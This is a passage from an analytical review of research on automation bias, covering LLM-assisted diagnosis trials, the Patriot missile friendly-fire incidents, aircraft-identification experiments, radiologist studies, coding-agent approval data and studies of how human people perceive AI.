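Before testing the traffic light described earlier, Qazi and colleagues studied whether doctors trained in AI literacy could resist bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

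The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

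| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These are averages over all six cases, so they understate the effect of the flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the doctors who got flawed advice on the other three chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time, about 29 percentage points less often than doctors who got good advice.

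The trial shows that doctors remain vulnerable to flawed advice after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group, so it did not measure whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly with the same advice, or much worse.

The study also had no group that worked without ChatGPT. A doctor given flawed advice loses the help that good advice would have given and may also be led into a mistake. The 14-point difference combines both effects, but only the second is automation bias.

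In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also objected that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor who read the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might have done equally badly. To test this, the trial would have needed a group that got the same errors from a person.

The objection doesn't make the mistakes any less dangerous for patients, but it affects what a course should teach. If doctors give too much weight to any diagnosis suggested to them, whether by a person or an LLM, lessons on how LLMs work address only a small part of the problem. Practice in forming and testing their own diagnoses would be more useful.

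Two other trials also could not measure the effect of AI training, because all their participants had received it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had 60 participants and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had 72. To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take it now or later, then test both groups with sound and flawed advice before the second group takes it.

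### A lecture and a practice case

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried a much shorter course on 185 second-year medical students who had not yet started work on the wards. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a patient, consulted an AI chatbot, and ranked them again.

The rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26, while the other 94 ended with the same accuracy. Students who had done worst alone gained the most. The chatbot helped overall, but 29% of the students whose accuracy changed became less accurate, even though they had attended a lecture on the limitations of AI shortly before.

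Students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Both those whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy worsened reported more influence than those whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues infer that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, and consider this consistent with automation bias.

The ratings are weak evidence for this. A student who changed a ranking because of the chatbot was right to call it influential, whether the change was good or bad. To find out whether students could tell good changes from bad ones, the researchers would have had to ask them whether the influence had helped. The before-and-after rankings are more convincing, but they can't show whether the lecture prevented any mistakes, because everyone attended it.

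Hayden and colleagues recommend combining coursework with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion afterwards. The discussion could turn the exercise into failure exposure for the 26 students who got worse, who might otherwise never learn that the chatbot had misled them.

### How the Army taught crews to trust Patriot

Alberdi (2009) calls it too simplistic to attribute over-reliance to complacent operators and treat training as the natural defence, as researchers and designers often do. The US Army's experience with its Patriot missile defence system supports this criticism, because the Army's training and doctrine encouraged crews to over-rely on the system.

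John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the friendly-fire incidents of 2003. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that the system can run in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if a person authorises the engagement, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless a person stops it.

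Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where there is more air traffic and a much greater chance of misidentifying an aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for Patriot crews to manage each step of an engagement, so the crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was very confident in Patriot after the war. It then staffed the crews with less experienced people and trained them less. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues.

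The remaining training was mostly what an Army inquiry later criticised as "rote drills". Crews qualified by carrying out set procedures correctly. Such drills reward speed and accuracy in following steps but give people little practice in deciding whether a target is real. Hawley argues that the drills made operators as brittle as the software, meaning that neither could cope with unusual or ambiguous situations.

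Hawley warned about over-reliance on automation in a 1992 paper on air defence. More than a decade later, a technical specialist who had investigated the 2003 incidents told him the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

### The shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Kahn and colleagues count a third friendly-fire incident, in which someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and targeted it.

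In the first, Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. Commanders then ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before the system engaged anything.

The F-18 was shot down under this new arrangement:

1. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
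2. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement.
3. The batteries under his command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
4. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where it expected one, but its seeker found the F-18.

Hawley writes that the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. This makes the second shootdown partly a case of mode confusion, like the Asiana crash. To foresee what his order would do, the director needed to know how the modes worked and which one was active. A lesson that Patriot sometimes misidentifies targets would not have given him that knowledge.

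An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, responded by forbidding them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of combat. Trust in the system had been too high, but now the units could hardly use it for the job it did best. The change did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came.

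### What changed afterwards, and the Navy's alternative

The Army now accepts that Patriot is not always right. Training includes situations like those of 2003, a form of failure exposure, and teaches crews how to query the system to confirm or reject its identification of a target.

Hawley thinks the Army's training falls well short. The Army has not made it much longer, and it reassigns people before they become proficient. In tests of new software, the same kinds of incident still happen, especially when events depart from the script and operators face something they have not practised. The Berlin experiments point to the same limitation, since practice with one failure did not prepare students for a different one.

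The US Navy's Aegis system can do much the same as Patriot, including firing without human input, but Kahn and colleagues argue that the Navy organised its use around human decisions. Several sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be malfunctioning.

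Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's policies can increase or reduce automation bias, and they present the USS *Vincennes* as proof that a sceptical approach has its own risks. But the manual dates from three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, so it is poor evidence of what that crew had learned. Although the manual encourages some caution, its rules require the crew to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct friendly signal comes back. A sailor who doubts the equipment and follows that rule could still fire on an airliner.

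The comparison between the services is suggestive at best, because both systems have had few disasters and the Army and Navy differ in far more than training. Patriot's history is stronger evidence, because the shootdowns came after the Army changed its guidance and training while keeping the same basic system. But the Army was also using Patriot in a new war against different threats, so training was probably only one of the causes.

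Hawley doubts that any course can fully solve the problem. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and that expecting them to do it reliably is, in many respects, unreasonable. He still recommends hard practice cases and enough time in the job for crews to learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely.

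## Whether familiarity with AI and professional experience reduce over-reliance

Hawley wanted to give Patriot crews more time in the job, which assumes that experience teaches people when to rely on a machine. But people gain different kinds of experience. A radiologist with 20 years in the profession may never have used AI, while a first-year student may use a chatbot every day. A pharmacist may know little about AI in general but have worked with the same prescribing software for a decade.

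The checking rule, *q*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, suggests that professional experience, long use of one system and general familiarity with AI should affect checking differently. Professional experience makes wrong answers easier to recognise, which raises *q*, the chance that a check catches an error. It also often lowers *c*, the time and effort a check takes, and both changes make checking more worthwhile. Long use of a dependable system raises the user's estimate of *p*, the chance that an output is right, so the user checks less. General familiarity with AI could raise or lower that estimate, depending on whether the person has mostly heard that AI is brilliant or that it makes things up.

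### Spotting enemy aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how general familiarity with AI affects reliance on it. They expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to over-rely on it, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. This would be a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

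In 2022, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could not see every feature of the aircraft.

After most of their answers, participants received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the source as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

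Horowitz and Kahn also gave each person a score for AI background:

- **Familiarity (two-fifths of the score):** whether the person had heard, read or learned about AI.
- **Experience (two-fifths):** whether the person could program, and whether they had used applications that they recognised as AI.
- **Knowledge (one-fifth):** two quiz questions, which got less weight because only 25 of 9,016 people answered both correctly.

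The table gives the estimated chance that a person changed their answer after advice from the AI.

| Measure of background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as slight algorithm aversion among people with the least background, automation bias among those with a little more, and a levelling off among those with the most.

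### What the curve measures

The curve includes every change of answer, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, so it shows how easily the AI swayed people but not whether they were right to switch. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that people with more background rejected more bad advice, or that they rejected more advice of both kinds, like the user who saw a general warning in the earlier worked example. It is also odd to treat a 20% switching rate as a sign of aversion among people with the least background but a 16% rate as appropriate among those with the most.

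An appendix to Horowitz and Kahn's paper has better evidence on whether people followed the AI selectively. It looks at people who had done badly during practice and counts how often they changed a wrong answer to a right one, or a right answer to a wrong one. The share of changes that corrected a wrong answer rose from about 50% among those with the least AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. This suggests that background helped these people choose when to follow the AI, though the measure leaves out correct advice they rejected.

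The top end of the curve is also less certain than the table makes it look. In the regression, a person with a background score of *x* has odds of switching equal to those of a person with a score of zero multiplied by

e^(1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²)

If the switching rate starts at 20% for a score of zero, the formula predicts that it peaks at 25% at a score of about 0.42 and falls to 16% at a score of 1. The 16% is an extrapolation, because the highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%. So the people with the most background probably switched about as often as those with the least.

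The average score was 0.23, which puts most people on the rising part of the fitted curve, where more background went with *more* switching. If the same is true of individuals as they learn, a short introduction to AI could take a complete beginner to the point where reliance is highest. The experiment can't establish this, because it compared different people at one moment and didn't teach them about AI. The simple averages, without the regression, peak at a lower score than the fitted curve, around 0.2.

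The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Switching answers is hardly a bias in someone who is guessing. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Skill at the task seems to have affected switching about as much as knowledge of AI did.

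### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To test for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

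| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI background score | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Practice rounds right | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimates are about twice as high as the simple percentages because they cover only rounds with wrong advice, while the 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the rounds in the third row. The AI's advice was randomly right or wrong, so about half the rounds had wrong advice, and dividing 20 and 143 by half the totals gives roughly 8% and 18%. Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI therefore changed the estimates very little.

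On either calculation, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. This probably understates their advantage because, with only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only people who were initially right. The cadets were better at the task, so they presumably started with more right answers that wrong advice could change.

The finding that both groups rejected right advice about equally often is much weaker. Only about half of the rounds had right advice, so a rejection rate of 44% of all rounds would mean that people rejected almost 90% of the right advice they got, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues seem to have counted everyone who kept their first answer, including people who were already right and whose answer the AI confirmed. The totals support this reading, because 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice,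 makes 524 rounds, close to the 516 in the table. A fair measure of aversion would include only people whose first answer was wrong and who then got the right answer from the AI.

### Whether training made the difference

West Point teaches all cadets about AI and made "The Human and the Machine" its academic theme for 2024–25. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the result, but say they cannot prove it. Horowitz was more hopeful in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), where he said the study suggests that training to reduce automation bias in military personnel "could be effective". He also said the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military.

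The evidence doesn't fully support the headline, because nobody compared trained cadets with untrained ones. West Point also selects its students, and these cadets were volunteers who received a small amount of course credit. They all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

The cadets were also surveyed three years after the public. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the cadets had seen much more of what LLMs get wrong. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person would still know little about AI in 2025. But news about chatbots could easily change how far people trust an AI's advice, which is the question here. The cadets tended to disagree that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while the public tended to agree. This difference could reflect what the cadets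 had been taught or simply the year in which they answered.

If AI education explained the difference, we might expect people with higher AI background scores to follow wrong advice less often. In the regression, the score had no detectable effect once the researchers controlled for each person's group. This counts against the idea that general AI knowledge protected the cadets, but not decisively. The regression tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn found. West Point might also teach something the score doesn't measure, such as the habit of confirming a target before acting.

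Skill at the task could also explain the gap between the groups. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public did little better than chance. But practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice either, and the gap remained after the adjustment. Five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill, and skill may have had two opposite effects. Skilled people give more correct first answers, which wrong advice could overturn, but they are also more likely to stick to those answers.

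The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, counting advice from both the AI and the human analyst. The description made almost no difference to how often members of the public changed theirs. Paying attention to testing is sensible in real life, but it could not help anyone in this experiment, because the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong just as often.

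The comparison is good evidence that one group of future officers was harder to mislead than a group of young civilians. To show that a course caused the difference, researchers would need the same kind of trial as for doctors, with cadets randomly assigned to take the course now or later.

### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

Knowing the work protects people from over-reliance more directly than knowing about AI does. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how well this protection works with 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. Each rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for every image. Its first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

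| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested the system only on such cases would see no reason to worry about its junior staff. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

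Moderate experience made surprisingly little difference to overall accuracy, but it did help when the AI suggested a more suspicious rating than the image deserved. In those cases, inexperienced radiologists moved further towards the AI's rating than either of the other groups. This kind of mistake can send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

As in the trial of AI-trained doctors, everyone received suggestions, so the fall in accuracy is not all automation bias. The comparison between levels of experience is more informative, though it doesn't show whether very experienced radiologists resist the AI better or are just better at reading mammograms.

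*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids part of this problem, because its nine readers checked the same 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. The false alarms apparently had no effect on the very experienced readers as a group, but that group was very small.

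### Junior and senior doctors

Two clinical studies from 2026 found the same pattern. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 15 fictional breast cases to 20 radiology residents, who are qualified doctors training in the specialty. Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging placement.

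Each case came with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer, which was wrong in about half of the cases a resident saw. Junior residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For senior residents, the figures were nearly the same, at 90.7% and 89.3%. When the AI wrongly rated a cancer as lower risk, junior residents chose the right next step only 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the AI was right.

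The senior residents could tell when the AI was wrong. They gave its wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while the junior residents gave them 3. So the juniors had some doubts too, but often followed the AI anyway.

Differences between the tasks may explain why doctors still in training resisted wrong advice almost completely, while Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did not. The residents read written descriptions of the images, so someone else had already found and described the abnormality. The wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points. A doctor who has learned what an irregular mass usually means can see that a low risk estimate doesn't fit the description. Dratsch's radiologists had to judge the image themselves, which makes a wrong suggestion harder to refute.

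Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, studied 21 clinicians and medical students who decided whether to refer children for an autism assessment. In half of the cases, software highlighted relevant behaviours in the child's notes and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, people who had not completed their medical training never made the right decision, while those who had completed it were right two-thirds of the time.

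Those percentages are based on four decisions in one group and six in the other. The difference was statistically significant, but one or two different answers would have changed the result completely. In one of the two cases with a wrong suggestion, the researchers had also forgotten to remove a sentence stating that the child had autism. When the software suggested otherwise, only two of six participants made the right decision.

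When the suggestions were right, the trained clinicians did slightly worse than the trainees, making 9 of 16 decisions correctly against the trainees' 11 of 16. Leroy and colleagues think that expertise protects against automation bias but can make people ignore good advice. A difference of two decisions is far too small to establish this, although the idea is plausible. Senior doctors may be more sceptical of AI because they trained without it.

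A sceptical doctor with no extra skill should reject more wrong advice but also lose some of the benefit of right advice, whereas a skilled doctor should do well with either. In the mammography experiment and among the radiology residents, the more experienced doctors were at least as accurate as the others when the AI was right. That points to skill, or at least means that any scepticism did not lower their accuracy in those cases.

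The evidence fairly consistently suggests that professional experience reduces automation bias, but each study is small and none could assign participants their level of experience. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) considers the evidence too limited to establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. How much seniority protects against that harm is similarly uncertain.

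### Letting a coding agent work alone

Lyell and Coiera found that people tend to check automation less when it is consistently accurate, but most experiments last only an hour or two. AI coding agents, which write software and take actions such as running commands or deleting files, provide a longer record. An agent can ask for permission before each action, and the company that runs it can count how often people say yes.

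Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by experience. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent act without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work it does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

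Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach could be a sensible way to use limited attention, like checking the red outputs in the traffic-light example and accepting the green ones.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of careful supervision than they seem. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but a user who has switched off approval requests can stop it only by interrupting. More interruptions may therefore just replace refusals. People also interrupt for other reasons. In Anthropic's analysis, they did so to supply missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

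The rise in automatic approval is also ambiguous. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while to find the setting. People who reach 750 sessions are enthusiasts, and they may have been more trusting on their first day than those who gave up after ten sessions. Most importantly, the data do not show how many harmful actions users let through, so it is unclear whether their reliance became more or less appropriate.

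### Saying yes fifty times

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured automation bias directly. Anthropic had noticed that users approved 97% of permission requests, but that rate alone does not show automation bias, because nearly all of the requests may have been harmless. So the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

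Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They seem to have stopped reading the requests because so many in a row had been harmless.

Tiredness or boredom could produce the same decline. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest. They were working in a test environment, where a deleted file would do them no harm, so they had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own project. Anthropic published the results to support replacing these requests with an automated check, which gave it an interest in showing that people approve them badly. Even so, a catch rate of 17% at the start of a session is very low and suggests that many of these professionals were already in the habit of approving requests.

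People remain careful about some of what an agent does. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. A plan is a decision about what the user wants, so it may be more interesting to read and easier to judge than a line of code.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a survey of 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, for example by exposing a password. Careful professionals had kept the habit of reviewing code from before agents existed, but many had no equivalent habit for actions.

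Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved agent actions without close review more often than those who were not. The most likely explanation is that heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, so this doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it does suggest that awareness alone is not enough to make them careful. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also approved more actions without close review.

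Knowledge of the task may still help people who have stopped checking every step. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and separated knowledge of the problem from experience with the tool. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert when the task is to automate the accounts. Experts delegated more: each of their messages set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those led by experts ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those led by novices.

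This fits the clinical results, since people who understand the work can recognise and repair a mistake. But the measure is partly circular. An AI rated each user's expertise from the conversation, and one sign it used was whether the user corrected the agent, so people who caught mistakes were more likely to be rated as experts.

### When using AI weakens the protection

Professional experience protects against over-reliance only while people keep the skills they gained. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before AI came into routine use, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

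The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference. Sánchez treats the difference as a preliminary sign of lost skill. If the loss is real, long use of an AI system could increase over-reliance by giving doctors fewer reasons to check and by making them worse at noticing what the system has missed. Today's senior doctors learned to read scans and find adenomas before they had AI, so their resistance to its mistakes may not predict how well doctors who train with AI from the beginning will resist them after the same number of years.

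## Whether experience makes AI seem less human, and whether that reduces over-reliance

Using a system can also change what a person thinks it is. Someone may at first treat a chatbot as a thinking partner and, after months of odd mistakes, come to see it as a program that produces text. If people trust a machine too much because they see it as having a mind, this change would be another way experience reduces automation bias.

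The argument is that using AI makes it seem less human, and that people who see it as less human rely on it more appropriately. Either claim could be true without the other, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

### Intelligence and feelings

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as intentions or feelings, to a machine. Psychologists usually divide the mental traits into two dimensions. One is intelligence, which some papers call agency, and it includes abilities such as reasoning, planning and remembering. The other is the capacity for sensations and emotions, and people's ratings of consciousness correlate mostly with this dimension. Psychologists call it "experience", but "feelings" is clearer here because experience also means practice with a system.

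People rate AI much higher on thinking than on feeling. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT's mental capacities from 1 to 100. The average was 59 for traits related to intelligence and 12 for those related to feelings. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) surveyed 529 people, and ChatGPT scored higher on thinking than infants, animals and robots, but lower on feelings than everything except robots.

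The intelligence ratings are an awkward measure of anthropomorphism because they also reflect how capable a system seems. A person who agrees that ChatGPT can "remember things" may only mean that it can refer back to an earlier message. If the same person gives it a lower rating after seeing it make mistakes, they may have decided that it is less able, not less human. Ratings of feelings are less affected by this problem.

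### Why use might make a machine seem less human

The most influential theory of anthropomorphism is by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007). Kühne, Peter and colleagues (2024), who tested parts of it in *How Does Children's Anthropomorphism of a Social Robot Develop Over Time?*, describe three factors that lead people to anthropomorphise. People know a lot about humans and apply this knowledge to an unfamiliar thing unless something corrects it. They also want to predict what the thing will do, and they want company.

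The first two factors suggest that people should anthropomorphize a machine less as they learn about it. Someone who knows how a robot vacuum cleaner steers does not need to explain its path by what it "wants". But knowing how a chatbot works does not take away a lonely person's wish for company, so the theory does not predict the same decline for everyone.

Lemaignan, Fink and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Correlates of Anthropomorphism*, proposed a model of how this develops in people who use a robot repeatedly:

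1. **Initialisation**, which lasts from a few seconds to a few hours. The robot is new, its behaviour looks complex, and anthropomorphism rises to a peak.
2. **Familiarisation**, which lasts up to several days. The user learns to predict the robot and increasingly treats it as a tool, so anthropomorphism falls.
3. **Stabilisation**, which lasts much longer. Anthropomorphism settles at a level that may be zero or may remain fairly high.

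An unexpected action by the robot can make it seem more human again for a while. People also expect more human qualities from a robot meant for play or company than from one meant for security or rescue work. Lemaignan and colleagues drew on a long field study and child-robot experiments, but they called their account of the thinking behind these phases speculative.

If the model is right, a study's result can depend on when it takes its measurements. A study that compares people before and after their first conversation with a chatbot will find a rise, while one that compares the first day with the second month will find a fall.

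### Two months with a toy robot

The best evidence for a decline in how human AI seems comes from children. Kühne and colleagues gave Dutch families a Cozmo, a toy robot that looks like a small bulldozer, with a face on a screen, and makes speech-like sounds. They analysed answers from 342 children aged eight or nine, who rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, four statements such as "Cozmo can think for itself". The children answered after seeing a short video of the robot, again after playing with it for half an hour, and then about every two weeks.

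The children fell into two groups that developed differently. The table gives the average for all the children and the estimates for each group from the researchers' statistical model.

| When | All children | Larger group (266) | Smaller group (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the robot | 2.88 | 3.10 | 2.14 |
| After the first half-hour | 3.42 | 3.63 | 2.71 |
| Two weeks later | 3.43 | 3.66 | 2.61 |
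| Four weeks later | 3.28 | 3.57 | 2.25 |
| Six weeks later | 3.24 | 3.57 | 2.12 |
| Eight weeks later | 3.22 | 3.55 | 2.10 |

The averages rise, stay level and then fall, much as Lemaignan's model predicts, although the fall starts later than predicted. The fall is small and comes mostly from the smaller group, who ended about where they had started. The other children hardly changed after the first day. On average, Cozmo still seemed more human to the children after two months than before they met it.

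It is also unclear whether experience caused the decline. After the first session nobody asked the children to play with the robot, so some may have lost interest and stopped using it. Their answers would then reflect the novelty wearing off rather than anything they learned from regular use.

Other studies of robots have mixed results. *One size fits all* reports that people saw a Cozmo as more human on the third day than on the first, which fits an early rise. Kühne and colleagues describe a study in which 12 children kept a reading robot for two weeks. The number who attributed emotions and personality to it rose from two to nine, while the number who called it aware or alive fell from 12 to eight. A researcher who asked only one of these questions would have reported a clear trend, but its direction would have depended on the question.

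Learning about robots without using them did not reliably reduce anthropomorphism either. Children who had seen more real robots on television, online and in print before the study were more likely to keep seeing Cozmo as human. Kühne and colleagues point out that the media tend to show robots with advanced abilities. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, discusses an experiment by van Straten and colleagues with 144 children of the same age. The researchers concluded that children may not see a humanoid robot as closer to a technology than to a person, even after adults repeatedly tell them that it is.

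### What use does to people's view of chatbots

Adults who use LLMs are closer to the people whose automation bias matters most. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with US adults. Participants watched a video of up to five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The machine video explained how LLMs generate text, the tool video covered what they are good for, and the companion video described them as social partners with intentions.

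In the second experiment, 604 people also answered eight factual questions with the help of an invented LLM called Theta. They rated the mental capacities of LLMs either before or after this task, at random, so any difference between the two groups should come from using Theta's answers.

Overall there was no significant difference. In the companion group, people who had already used Theta's answers gave LLMs lower scores for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and knowing things (5.41 on a seven-point scale, against 5.83). Their scores were also lower in the tool group (4.79 against 5.33). Scores for emotional capacities, which included free will and self-awareness, did not change.

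This is weak evidence of a decline. The two differences have *p*-values of 0.042 and 0.015, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four groups. Theta was also unusually bad. Half of its answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, so people had good reason to think less of its reasoning. Since its emotional scores stayed the same, they probably concluded that LLMs were less competent rather than less human.

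Chen and colleagues also compared the second experiment, from August 2025, with the first, from November 2024. The average score for cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while the score for emotional capacities stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. But the two experiments involved different people, and LLMs had changed in those nine months.

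Other studies of LLMs found the opposite pattern to a decline. In a 2024 paper, Colombatto and Fleming reported on a July 2023 survey about ChatGPT. People who used such tools more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. The survey compared different people at one time, and a University of Waterloo announcement left the question of how the same people's views change to future research.

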